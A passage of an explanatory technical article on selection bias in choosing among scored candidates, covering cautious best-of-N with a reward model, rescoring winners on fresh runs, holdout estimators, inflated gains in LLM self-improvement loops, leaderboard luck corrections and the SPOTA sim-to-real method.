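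The laundry answer also ignored an instruction to write the final number after four hash signs, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. They report that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number, though not always in the required format. They also report that the penalty filters out the badly formatted answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers that the marking program could read.

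Format may also partly explain the low scores on MATH-500. No method exceeded 13.6%, while LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* lists 48.9% for the same language model. There is no such gap on GSM8K, for which NVIDIA's *Model Information* lists 77.7%. Differences in prompts and length limits could also explain part of the gap on MATH-500.

This reward model is also weak at judging whether an answer follows instructions. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the card for a smaller scorer, lists the larger model's score on the "precise instruction following" part of a public benchmark as 26.9, where guessing would give 25. The penalty may have helped so much because it made up for this weakness. Discarding badly formatted answers or taking a majority vote among the answers might achieve much of the same gain. Yu and colleagues found that caution held up better at large N than the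 chi-squared method, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson, but they did not test these two simpler rules.

### The strength of the penalty and the choice of target

To test the strength of the penalty, Yu and colleagues ranked answers by (1 − λ) × score − λ × error, so that λ = 1 means the penalty alone. They also tried a random target, as in the original exploration method. These are the accuracies on GSM8K for each value of λ:

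| Target and measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model features, peak | 78.9% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Reward-model features, N = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random features, peak | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Random features, N = 512 | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

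At the best setting, λ = 0.8, one standard deviation of extra unfamiliarity cancels four standard deviations of score, so the score mainly affects the choice between answers that look about equally familiar. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that λ needs no careful tuning holds on GSM8K for values from 0.6 to 1, but on the other two datasets the penalty alone did better than the combination. The best λ depends on how reliable the scorer is for the task, and finding that out requires questions with known answers. The paper's appendix gives the setting as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, but only 0.8 fits the main results.

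With random features, the peak was never higher than with the score alone. Yu and colleagues infer that the target must represent differences that matter for the task. The comparison doesn't show whether the features have to come from the reward model itself, since features from another trained language model might work too.

A predictor with the same design as the target had about half the training error of the best simple one (0.127 against 0.255), but the penalty based on it gave a lower peak accuracy (about 80% against 82.7%). Yu and colleagues explain that it reproduced the features of unusual answers too well. A simple predictor may also have high errors because some features are too complex for it. This is one of the causes of error that Burda and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it did no visible harm in this test.

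### The theorem and its assumptions

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats plain best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The predictor's training answers vary only in certain "familiar" directions. The true reward and the reward model are both linear. The true reward depends only on the familiar directions, and the reward model is exactly correct in those directions but can be wrong by any amount in the others.

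An answer's score is therefore its true reward plus an error that comes from the unfamiliar part. Let τ and σ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the error, and let M be the average maximum of N standard normal draws, which is close to √(2 ln N) for large N. The highest score averages M√(τ² + σ²). As in the normal case of Smith and Winkler's method, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of it is real on average, so

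true reward with best-of-N = Mτ²/√(τ² + σ²)

true reward with perfect choices = Mτ

If τ and σ are equal, plain best-of-N obtains 71% of the available reward for any N, and its shortfall grows with M. With a large enough penalty and enough outputs in the predictor, caution's shortfall stays below a constant. Caution's advantage over plain best-of-N then grows at least in proportion to √(log N), and the share of the available reward that it misses approaches zero.

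Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. Under them, the true reward of best-of-N keeps rising with N, so the theorem does not cover the decline that caution is meant to prevent. The theorem also assumes a random target, the version that failed in the experiments, and subtracts the prediction error instead of its square. The proof requires the familiar and unfamiliar parts of an answer to be uncorrelated, which the theorem does not state as a condition.

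### Familiar mistakes and good unusual answers

The theorem also assumes that the scorer makes no mistakes about familiar features and that unfamiliar features never make an answer better. Real answers can violate both assumptions. In another GSM8K example, Mack sees a total of 50 birds over two days. One answer counted 50 birds on each day, repeated the mistake for a later pair of days, and got an average of 64.29 birds a day instead of 40. If such an answer ended in the required format, it would probably look like any other GSM8K answer and receive a small penalty. A software agent faces the same problem, because a command to delete a folder looks equally familiar whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of someone's work.

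The penalty also lowers the score of a correct answer that uses an unusual method. GSM8K is a mild test of this drawback because Llama's typical answer is usually right. The penalty would do more harm on problems where most answers are wrong in the same way and only a rare one is right, and those are the problems where drawing many answers could help most.

Selection can bias the penalty too. An agent that picks the most familiar-looking of 512 answers favours those whose prediction errors happen to be too low. This may be why accuracy with the penalty alone also fell about 1 to 2 points from its peak on each of the three sets.

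The evidence comes from one small language model, one penalized reward model and questions with checkable answers. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but did not test it on any. Caution can improve the choice, but it does not estimate how good that choice is. The short correct answer that rose to first place had a penalized score of 1.72. This score combines two rescaled quantities and is not a probability of being correct, so an agent with a 5% limit on risk could not compare it with that limit.

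## Scoring the winner again with fresh evaluations

An agent can avoid selection bias in its estimate of the chosen action's outcome by choosing with one set of simulation runs and then scoring the winner again with new runs.

Let c be the chosen candidate, μ(c) its true value, and V′(c) its new score. The choice of c depended only on the old scores, so it says nothing about the errors in the new one. If the new score would be unbiased for a candidate picked in advance, then

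average of V′(c), given the choice of c = μ(c)

This holds for any number of candidates and any way of choosing among them. It requires neither a prior nor a bound on the error.

In the twenty-action example, every action has a true risk of 10%, but the chosen one has usually caused no harm in its first 20 runs. In 20 fresh runs it causes harm twice on average, so the new estimate averages 10%. The probability that it causes no harm is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, in 20 fresh runs and 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, in 60. An agent that goes ahead whenever at least one action caused no harm in its first 20 runs does so 93% of the time. If it also requires 20 fresh runs without harm, it goes ahead 11% of the time, and if it requires 60, it almost never does.

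The agent has to leave the old runs out of the new estimate. If it pooled 20 clean runs with 20 fresh ones that included two harmful outcomes, it would get 2 in 40, or 5%, which is half the true risk.

Scoring the winner again adds few runs because only one action needs fresh ones. With the 95% upper bounds used earlier, an action picked in advance needs 59 clean runs to pass the 5% limit, and the best of twenty needs 117. Giving all twenty actions 117 runs takes 2,340 runs in total, compared with 459 for giving each action 20 runs and the winner another 59.

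A check this short also rejects many good actions. An action with a true 2% risk gets through 60 runs without harm only 30% of the time. With 200 fresh runs, the agent can allow up to four harmful outcomes and keep its 95% confidence. The action with a 2% risk then passes 63% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes less than once in 100,000 tries. If the winner fails, the agent needs a fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

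### Double Q-learning

Hado van Hasselt built the same separation into a learning algorithm in 2010. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate for that step toward

reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. The highest estimate is too high on average, and the update passes the excess back to earlier states. Suppose every state offers three worthless actions, and the errors in their estimates keep a standard deviation of one. Each update then adds 0.85 on average, and with γ at 0.99 the estimates climb toward 84, although the true return is zero.

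Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and after each step it updates one of them at random. To update A, it finds the next state's best action according to A but takes that action's value from B:

reward + γ × Q_B(next state, action with the highest Q_A)

Errors in table B did not affect which action ranked highest in table A, so they don't favour that action. Its value in B can still underestimate the best action's value, because the action ranked highest in A is sometimes a worse one with a lower value. The tables are also not fully independent, since each is updated partly from the other.

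### Holding back one score per candidate

A language model judge may give the same answer different scores on different calls. Suppose someone has a table with K such scores for every candidate and wants to estimate how well best-of-N would do with this judge. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) work out when the table allows an unbiased estimate. They consider a selection rule that averages J scores per candidate and picks the candidate with the highest average. The rule's value is the chosen candidate's long-run average score from the judge.

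They prove that an exactly unbiased estimate exists if J is smaller than K. Otherwise, none exists without further assumptions about the scores. The Holdout estimator uses J = K − 1. With three scores per candidate, one chooses a winner by two scores and evaluates it by the third, repeats this with each of the other scores held back in turn, and averages the three results. This average is unbiased for a rule that chooses by two scores, but not for one that uses all three.

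The smallest case shows why. Take two candidates that pass the judge's test with probabilities p and q, and a rule that tests each once, picks the one that passes, and tosses a coin if the results are the same. It picks the first candidate with probability 1/2 + (p − q)/2, so its value is

p × [1/2 + (p − q)/2] + q × [1/2 − (p − q)/2] = (p + q)/2 + (p − q)²/2

The winner's expected value contains p², where p and q are the two candidates' probabilities of passing. With one pass-or-fail result per candidate, the average of any estimate has the form a + bp + cq + dpq, which has no p² term and so cannot equal the winner's expected value for every p and q. With a second result for each candidate, p² can be estimated, because it is the probability that the first candidate passes twice. In general, when the winner is chosen by J scores per candidate, its expected value includes powers up to J +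 1. K scores per candidate can produce only powers up to K, so an unbiased estimate needs at least J + 1 scores per candidate.

Scoring the winner once more avoids the impossibility, which applies only to a fixed table of scores collected before the choice. If the agent tests both candidates once, picks one and tests that one again, the new result averages exactly (p + q)/2 + (p − q)²/2. With 16 candidates and four scores each, rescoring only the winner brings the total to 65 judge calls, compared with 80 for rescoring every candidate.

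Scoring each candidate more times doesn't always improve the choice. Shah and Li give an example with two candidates whose true means are 0 and 0.5 and whose scores have errors of exactly +1 or −1. The chosen candidate's expected true mean is 0.375 when the choice uses one score per candidate, but 0.344 when it uses the average of two. It falls because, with these unusual errors, the worse candidate wins more often after two scores than after one.

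### What an unbiased estimate costs

Holdout removes the bias but often increases the scatter. These results, calculated from Shah and Li's formulas, are for two equally good candidates with normal errors of standard deviation one. "Reused" means taking the higher average score as the estimate, without correction.

| Scores per candidate | Mean squared error, Holdout | Mean squared error, reused | Bias, reused |
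|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.056 |

In the worst case, Holdout's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and Shah and Li prove that no unbiased estimator based on the same table can improve on that rate. Biased estimators can reach 1/K. Holdout is slower because each score helps pick the winner in every round except its own. When the candidates are close, this makes the errors in different rounds positively correlated, so averaging the rounds cancels less of the error.

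The better estimate depends on how many decisions are averaged. For one decision with 16 scores per candidate, the reused score is closer to the truth on average. Averaging over 100 such decisions removes most of the scatter but leaves the bias. The squared error of the average estimate is then about 0.001 with Holdout and 0.020 with reused scores. Holdout is therefore better for estimating how an agent performs in general.

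With more candidates, either estimate can have the smaller error, even for a single decision. Shah and Li simulated a pool of eight equally good candidates, with 16 scores for each. When the rule chose among four of them, the squared error was 0.045 for Holdout and 0.080 for reused scores. When it chose among all eight, the squared error was 0.18 for Holdout and 0.15 for reused scores.

Holdout's rotating scheme made better use of an existing table of scores than the simplest design, which chooses by one score per candidate and spends all further calls on the winner. When every score required a new call to the judge, the simplest design had about 20% less variance for the same number of calls. For an agent that runs its own simulations, this favours using all runs after the first round to re-evaluate the winner.

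### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Some systems built on language models try to improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, scoring it on a small set of tasks, and keeping it if it beats the current version. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied how far the reported gains from such a loop exceed the real ones.

In their model, the true effects of the proposed changes have a standard deviation of s, and the errors specific to each proposal have a standard deviation of e. If the loop picks the best-looking of K proposals on a fresh set of tasks, its measured gain is too high on average by

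(1 − w) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four proposals, and w is the usual shrinkage weight. If s is 3 percentage points and e is 6, the overstatement is 5.5 points. Using sixteen times as many tasks would cut e to 1.5 points and the overstatement to 0.7. The full formula also includes an error that all the proposals share, because the loop compares them with the same current version on the same tasks. This error averages zero on a fresh set of tasks.

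The overstatement is larger among accepted changes when most proposals do harm. Suppose a change makes the system worse by exactly e, the standard deviation of the measurement error. The measured effect is right on average before selection. But the loop accepts the change only if the error exceeds +e, which happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages 1.53e. So when the loop accepts the change, it records an average gain of 0.53e, even though the change makes the system worse by e.

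Harmful proposals were common when Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own one-sentence instructions. The models made four proposals in each round, and Hu and Tang also scored every proposal on 600 tasks that the loop never used. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting.

The main study used hypotheses and a design fixed in advance. After 20 rounds, the loops that selected on 16 tasks had scores of their own that were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the unused tasks. The gap was 1 to 5 points for loops that selected on 256 tasks. The bigger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions by type (the TREC task), raising the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference on grade-school mathematics.

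A further experiment began with instructions that were already good. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published program that optimizes instructions. These are average gains in percentage points, and Banking77 is a set of customers' messages to a bank that the model has to sort:

| System and task | Selection tasks | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from good instructions, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
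| Loop from good instructions, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop from good instructions, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop from good instructions, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |

The loop figures come from only four runs each. Four more runs gave a similar picture of the overstatement.

None of the stricter rules tested for accepting a change beat simply keeping whatever scored better. Select-then-confirm, which puts fresh validation inside the loop, picks the best proposal on half of the tasks and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. With 16 tasks, it ended 1.6 points behind the simple rule on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A Bayesian rule, with a prior from earlier runs, ended 2.1 points behind. An ordinary significance test did worst on TREC, where it gave up 7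 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12 with the larger.

Part of the reason is probably that eight tasks are too few to choose or confirm with, since a single task moves the score by 12.5 points. The loop also reuses the confirming half in every round, so it is no longer fresh after the first. Hu and Tang suggest another reason, which they call lock-in. A version that was accepted partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused tasks, and later proposals have to beat that score, so the simple rule becomes stricter over time. With 16 tasks, the measured gains of changes accepted against such a version were 5.2 points too high, whereas the formula for fresh tasks gave 9.7. Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

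Fresh validation was more useful for reporting the result than for guiding the loop. Scoring only the starting instructions and the current ones on 64 unused tasks takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop uses on its proposals. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused tasks.

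### Correcting a leaderboard without new tasks

A public leaderboard selects in the same way, by ranking the language model with the highest benchmark score first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much of the top score is due to luck by repeating the selection on existing data. They draw m tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's N tasks, rank the models on them, and subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. They average this difference over thousands of draws and multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on a smaller set of tasks are noisier than scores on the full benchmark.

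They make m smaller than N because the gaps between close competitors' original scores are partly luck, and a smaller m lets the new noise outweigh those gaps. Otherwise, a model that led by luck would keep leading in too many of the draws.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on fresh tasks. They split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, used one half to rank the models and compute the correction, and scored the same models on the other half. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. For the top-ranked model, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. These figures average the errors over the splits first, so they measure bias, and any single score can be much further off. In a simulation where the true scores were known, the correction cut the winner's bias from 1.41 points to 0.21 but reduced the typical size of its error only from 1.97 to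 1.55.

On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowers the two leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

The correction is estimated for each rank rather than each model, so it gives no reason to prefer a different model. The order is uncertain, though. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the repeated draws, and the third-place model came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in the leading group. Their method accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. It would not correct the score of a model that had seen the tasks in training, because that score would be too high on every draw.

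### Choosing a candidate that can pass the test

A fresh test can also fail to confirm a real improvement. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore take the later test into account when choosing which policy to submit to it. Their policies determine which treatment each person gets, such as which text message to send as a flu vaccination reminder. The test data come from an existing policy that assigned treatments at random with known probabilities.

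The test, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to people who received a treatment the new policy favours, and less to the others. If the new policy differs a lot from the old one, a few people get most of the weight and the estimate becomes noisy. The new policy passes if its z-score, the estimated improvement divided by its standard error, exceeds some minimum.

Suppose a change of treatment would bring each of 200 people an average benefit of 1. The test measures each person's benefit with a standard deviation of 5 for half of them and 50 for the other half. Changing everyone's treatment gives a total benefit of 200 with a standard error of about 502, so the expected z-score is 0.4. Changing it only for the 100 people with the smaller standard deviation gives a total benefit of 100 with a standard error of 50, so the expected z-score is 2. If the minimum z-score to pass is 1.64,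 the larger change passes 11% of the time and the smaller one 64%.

Bastani and colleagues derive the full range of policies that best trade off expected benefit against expected z-score. The most cautious stays near the old policy and shifts most where the benefit is large and easy to measure. From there, every gain in expected benefit lowers the expected z-score. In practice, one estimates the benefits and their variances from separate training data, picks one policy from this range, and tests it once. Errors in the training estimates can make the chosen policy worse, but the test remains unbiased because it uses real outcomes that played no part in the choice.

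This method changes the choice as well as the estimate, and it shifts the choice in much the same direction as pessimism does. But it avoids candidates whose benefit the test could not show, whereas pessimism penalizes uncertainty about how good a candidate is. It can therefore pass over the better policy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much one needs proof of the benefit.

### How a check wears out

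A fresh score is unbiased only if the agent accepts it, whatever it is. Suppose the agent checks its chosen action with 20 fresh runs and, if any ends in harm, moves on to another action and checks that one with 20 more. Although every run is new, the agent is again selecting the action with the luckiest runs, and the chance that at least one of the twenty actions passes is still 93%, the same as without any check.

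A check with more runs stays reliable over more attempts. With 60 runs per attempt, the chance that any of the twenty actions passes is 3.5%. An agent can also correct for up to twenty attempts, but then each action needs 117 clean runs again, so the agent saves runs only if it stops after one or a few attempts. An agent that has found an action by retrying can still get an unbiased estimate from one more set of runs, provided it doesn't start over if the result is poor.

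Repeatedly checking with the same data is harder to correct for, because each result influences which candidates come next. In Hu and Tang's loops, after 11 to 20 rounds on the same 16 tasks, the current version's score was inflated by 13.6 points more than the starting version's. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1.7 points. Drawing new tasks every round would stop the inflation from carrying over, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the final instructions were no better.

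In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial answer, the reusable holdout. The person or program searching for a good candidate never sees the held-out data and can only request a candidate's score from an intermediary. The intermediary computes the score on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training score and so reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added. After a set number of such disagreements, the search needs new held-out data.

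An agent can therefore query the held-out set many more times than an ordinary one, as long as few of the queries expose a candidate that did well only by luck. The method suits large datasets. An agent with 60 simulated runs could hardly use it, because noise strong enough to hide the individual runs would probably also hide the difference between a 5% risk and a 10% risk.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits the reuse instead. Its method, SIREN, starts after a search for better prompts has ended. It freezes the shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of questions that the search never used. It then splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to set a weight for every candidate and the other half to score them. SIREN reports the average weighted score with a confidence interval. The guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist. If someone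 searches for more candidates after seeing the result, the pool is no longer fresh.

On mathematics questions, with prompts found by random search, the highest score on the pool was on average 3.06 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.01 points of it. Most of the 3-point gap came from the difference between picking the top candidate and using SIREN's weighting, not from selection bias. The reference is the value of SIREN's own weighting, and with the setting Zhang and colleagues used, a candidate whose accuracy is 10 percentage points higher gets only about 11% more weight. Picking the top candidate should do better than this near-average of the shortlist. When they compared each method with what its own rule achieved on fresh questions, the errors were about the same, 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN.

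### Errors that fresh runs repeat

Fresh runs of the same simulator do not correct model error. In the earlier version of the example, the simulator leaves out the dangerous action's 50% risk, so the action passes 60 or 2,000 fresh runs as easily as it passed the first 20.

The check can even raise the average risk of the actions the agent approves. With 20 runs per action, the agent picks the dangerous action 38% of the time and otherwise picks one with a 10% risk of harm. If it then requires 60 clean fresh runs, the dangerous action always passes and the others almost never do. The agent acts less often, and its chance of causing harm falls from 25% to 19% per decision. But nearly every action it approves is now the dangerous one, so the risk of an approved action rises from 25% to 50%.

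A judge's persistent preferences have the same effect. If a language model always overrates long answers, it will overrate the winner again on the next call. Shah and Li simulated this by keeping part of each candidate's error the same in all its scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 around true means between 0 and 1. The holdout estimate was unbiased when none of the error persisted, but it was 0.04 too high when a tenth of the error variance persisted and 0.14 too high when four tenths did. Their guarantee also covers only the judge's average score, which may differ from people's opinion of the answer. All their tests used synthetic scores, so they don't show how independent a real judge's repeated scores are.

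A new evaluation can reveal model error only if it comes from a source that does not share the simulator's mistakes. The real outcomes in Bastani and colleagues' test meet this condition, at least for people like those in the data. Where real trials are too slow or dangerous, an agent can evaluate its choice in newly sampled simulators with different physical properties. This can expose a choice that depends on one simulator's settings, but not a mistake that all the simulators share.

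## Testing a robot policy on newly drawn simulators: SPOTA

Roboticists often train a policy in simulation because training on the robot is slow and can damage it. Before they run the policy on the robot, they need some idea of how well it will work. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, test each trained policy on newly drawn simulators and stop training once a policy passes. They call the method SPOTA, for simulation-based policy optimization with transferability assessment.

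SPOTA relies on *domain randomization*, training a policy in many simulators with different physical properties. For a robot that balances a ball on a plate, Muratore and colleagues varied about twenty properties, including the ball's mass, the friction, the strength of gravity and the delay before the motors respond. This favours policies that work across a range of values, whereas a policy trained in a single simulator may work only with that simulator's exact friction.

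Randomization also turns some model error into sampling error. A wrong friction value in a single simulator is model error. But if the simulators are drawn from a range that includes the true friction, drawing more of them reduces part of the error.

### The simulation optimization bias

Let J(θ) be the return of policy θ averaged over the whole assumed distribution of simulators, and let Ĵ(θ) be its average over the n simulators drawn for training. Let θ* be the policy with the highest J and θ̂ the one with the highest Ĵ. Muratore and colleagues define

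simulation optimization bias = average of Ĵ(θ̂) − J(θ*)

For any set of simulators, Ĵ(θ̂) is at least Ĵ(θ*), because θ̂ has the highest score on that set. The average of Ĵ(θ*) over repeated draws is J(θ*), so the bias can't be negative. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The term comes from a shorter paper by Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018).

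A similar argument shows that drawing more simulators never increases the bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out each simulator in turn. Each of those averages is at most the highest average that any policy gets on the same n simulators. The highest average score on n + 1 simulators is therefore, in expectation, no higher than the highest on n.

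This bias is not quite the selection bias defined at the start. It compares the chosen policy's score with the true value of the best policy, whereas selection bias compares it with the chosen policy's own true value. The difference is the *optimality gap*, the return a policy loses by not being the best one:

G(θ) = J(θ*) − J(θ)

selection bias = simulation optimization bias + average of G(θ̂)

### A catapult on Mars or Venus

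Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult that is about to fire straight up. The catapult is on Venus with a probability of 70% and on Mars otherwise, but the person doesn't know which. They can only set the extension of the spring, θ, and they want to fly as low as possible. With the paper's values, the height in metres is

Mars: 134.8 × (θ − 0.5)²

Venus: 169.1 × (θ − 1.5)²

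The best setting is about 1.25, which gives an average height of 30.1 metres. Someone who draws a single simulator and gets Venus will set the spring to 1.5 and predict a height of zero, but that setting's true average is 40 metres. If they get Mars, they will choose 0.5 and again predict zero, but the true average is 118 metres.

Lower is better here, so the bias makes the predicted height too low. These averages, in metres, follow from the paper's formulas:

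| Simulators drawn | Predicted height | True height | Simulation optimization bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.8 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 35.9 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 31.1 | 0.9 |

With 30 simulators, the catapult fires 1.8 metres higher than predicted. Half of this is the simulation optimization bias, and the other half is the optimality gap of the chosen setting.

### Estimating the gap

Nobody knows θ* in a real problem, so SPOTA estimates the gap from new simulators. It looks for the best policy for the new set and compares it with the candidate on that set:

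estimated gap = Ĵ(best policy for the new set) − Ĵ(candidate)

The first term averages J(θ*) plus the simulation optimization bias. The second averages the candidate's true value, because the new simulators played no part in training it. Therefore

average estimated gap = true gap + simulation optimization bias

The estimate is too high on average, which is safer than being too low. Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the average estimate is small, both terms are small.

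Muratore and colleagues check this with the catapult, adding a random error to each setting to imitate imperfect training. For 30 simulators they report a true gap of 4.23 metres, an estimated gap of 4.97 and a bias of 0.911. By the identity above, the two gaps should differ by 0.911, not 0.74. The formulas confirm the bias and give a true gap of about 4.5 and an average estimate of about 5.4. With 100 random repetitions, chance could easily explain the discrepancy.

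Testing the candidate on its own 30 simulators instead would give an average estimate of 3.6 metres, which is below the true gap. The estimate is conservative only if the simulators are new to the candidate.

### How SPOTA decides when to stop

In its first round, SPOTA draws five simulators and trains a candidate policy on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It then draws a new simulator and trains a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. It repeats this step until it has 20 reference policies.

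Next, SPOTA runs the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's simulator and records the difference in return. On the ball balancer, it averages 120 runs of each policy. Both policies get the same random seeds, and so the same starting positions and sensor noise, which removes much of the random variation from the difference. For example, if single returns had a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 14.1 for unrelated runs.

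Some differences are negative because training doesn't always find the best policy, so a reference policy can do worse than the candidate on the reference's own simulator. SPOTA then looks for another reference policy that beats the candidate on that simulator. If there is none, it sets the difference to zero.

To allow for chance, SPOTA uses the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded differences with replacement. It does this 1,000 times and takes the mean of each resample. If m is the mean of the original differences and q is the 5th percentile of the resampled means, then

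upper bound on the gap = 2m − q

If the bound is above a threshold, SPOTA starts another round with more simulators for both the candidate and the references. Otherwise it stops and keeps the candidate. Muratore and colleagues set the threshold at 50 for the ball balancer and 60 for a second robot, the cart-pole, and the final bounds were 46.42 and 55.14. Each step earns a reward of at most 1, so with the paper's discount factor the highest possible returns are about 865 and 918. The bounds therefore allow an average loss of about 5% of the maximum for the ball balancer and 6% for the cart-pole.

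The bound depends heavily on how good the reference policies are. SPOTA trains and tests them on the same simulators, which raises their scores and makes the candidate look worse. But if training starts from the candidate and makes no progress, the references will be copies of it, and the estimated gap will be zero no matter how poor the candidate is. Muratore and colleagues consider the reliability of training the method's most notable limitation. They suggest that standard methods from control engineering could supply better references when the system's equations are known.

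SPOTA tests candidates until one passes, and this repetition weakens the 95% confidence level, as it would for any check. If ten candidates each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. The upward bias in the estimate partly offsets this.

The assessment takes most of the computation. Each round requires 21 training runs, and with the paper's settings only a fifth of the training samples go to the candidate. Muratore and colleagues accept that training one policy on all the samples would probably make it more robust, but then they would have no estimate of the gap. A roboticist who only needs the policy's average return or failure rate could get an unbiased estimate with much less computation by running the finished policy in new simulators. The reference policies are needed only to estimate how much better another policy could do.

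### Tests on two robots

Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on real machines without further training. They ran each policy 40 times on a ball balancer, five times from each of eight starting positions. The ball balancer uses two motors to tilt a plate and bring a ball to the centre. They also ran each policy 10 times on a cart-pole, which moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright.

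Policies trained with PPO in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, failed in all but 2 trials on the ball balancer and in every trial on the cart-pole. They had solved both tasks in simulation. Most trials with policies trained in randomized simulators succeeded.

These results support domain randomization more than they support SPOTA's stopping rule. The other randomized method, EPOpt, trains on many simulators but concentrates on those where the policy does worst. Muratore and colleagues do not claim that SPOTA outperformed EPOpt on either robot. In simulation, policies from both methods maintained their performance over a wider range of physical properties than policies trained on a single simulator. EPOpt gave up some return under normal conditions to do better under difficult ones, such as low friction. A direct test of the stopping rule would compare policies with high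 and low bounds on the same robot to see whether the bound predicts real performance.

### What the bound covers

The bound applies to the average over the assumed distribution of simulators, but a roboticist usually has one robot. On the ball balancer, a policy could satisfy a bound of 46 while losing nothing in 19 of 20 simulators and the entire return in the twentieth. That policy would fail on a real robot that resembles the twentieth simulator.

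Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, derive a bound for a single real world. They assume that it behaves exactly like one of the simulators, and they measure a policy's loss against the best policy for that world. Suppose there are M simulators, and some policy loses at most C in each of them. The policy that randomization aims for has the highest average return, so its average loss is at most C too. Its loss in any one simulator is never negative, so its loss in the real world is at most

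M × C

If there are infinitely many simulators, Chen and colleagues divide C by the probability of drawing one close to the real world, and add a small term for the remaining difference. If that probability is 1%, the bound is about 100 times C. A wider range of simulators is more likely to include the real world, but it can reduce the probability of drawing a simulator close to it, which weakens the bound.

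Chen and colleagues also show that memory lets a policy adapt to the simulator it is in, as in NEUBAY, so the loss per step can shrink as the task gets longer. A policy without memory cannot do this in the worst case, and SPOTA's policies have no memory. Chen and colleagues' theory also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks beyond repair.

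None of these bounds covers an effect that every simulator leaves out. Muratore and colleagues saw a larger difference between simulation and reality on the cart-pole, and they suspect the cause was wear on a plastic gear, which their simulator did not model.

### Choosing the simulators with real trials

Real trials include effects that the simulators omit. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) uses such trials to choose the distribution of simulators. Its method, Bayesian Domain Randomization or BayRn, starts with five distributions that have different means and variances for properties such as mass and length. It trains a policy on each and runs every policy five times on the robot. It fits a statistical model to the results to predict the real return of a policy trained on any distribution. It then trains a new policy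 on the distribution with the greatest expected improvement, tests it on the robot, and updates the model. It repeats this step up to 15 times, so it needs at most 100 real runs in total.

The method looks for simulators that produce policies with high real returns, which may not be the simulators that match the robot most closely. In a test where another simulator stood in for the robot, the method still found the masses of two moving parts to within 4%.

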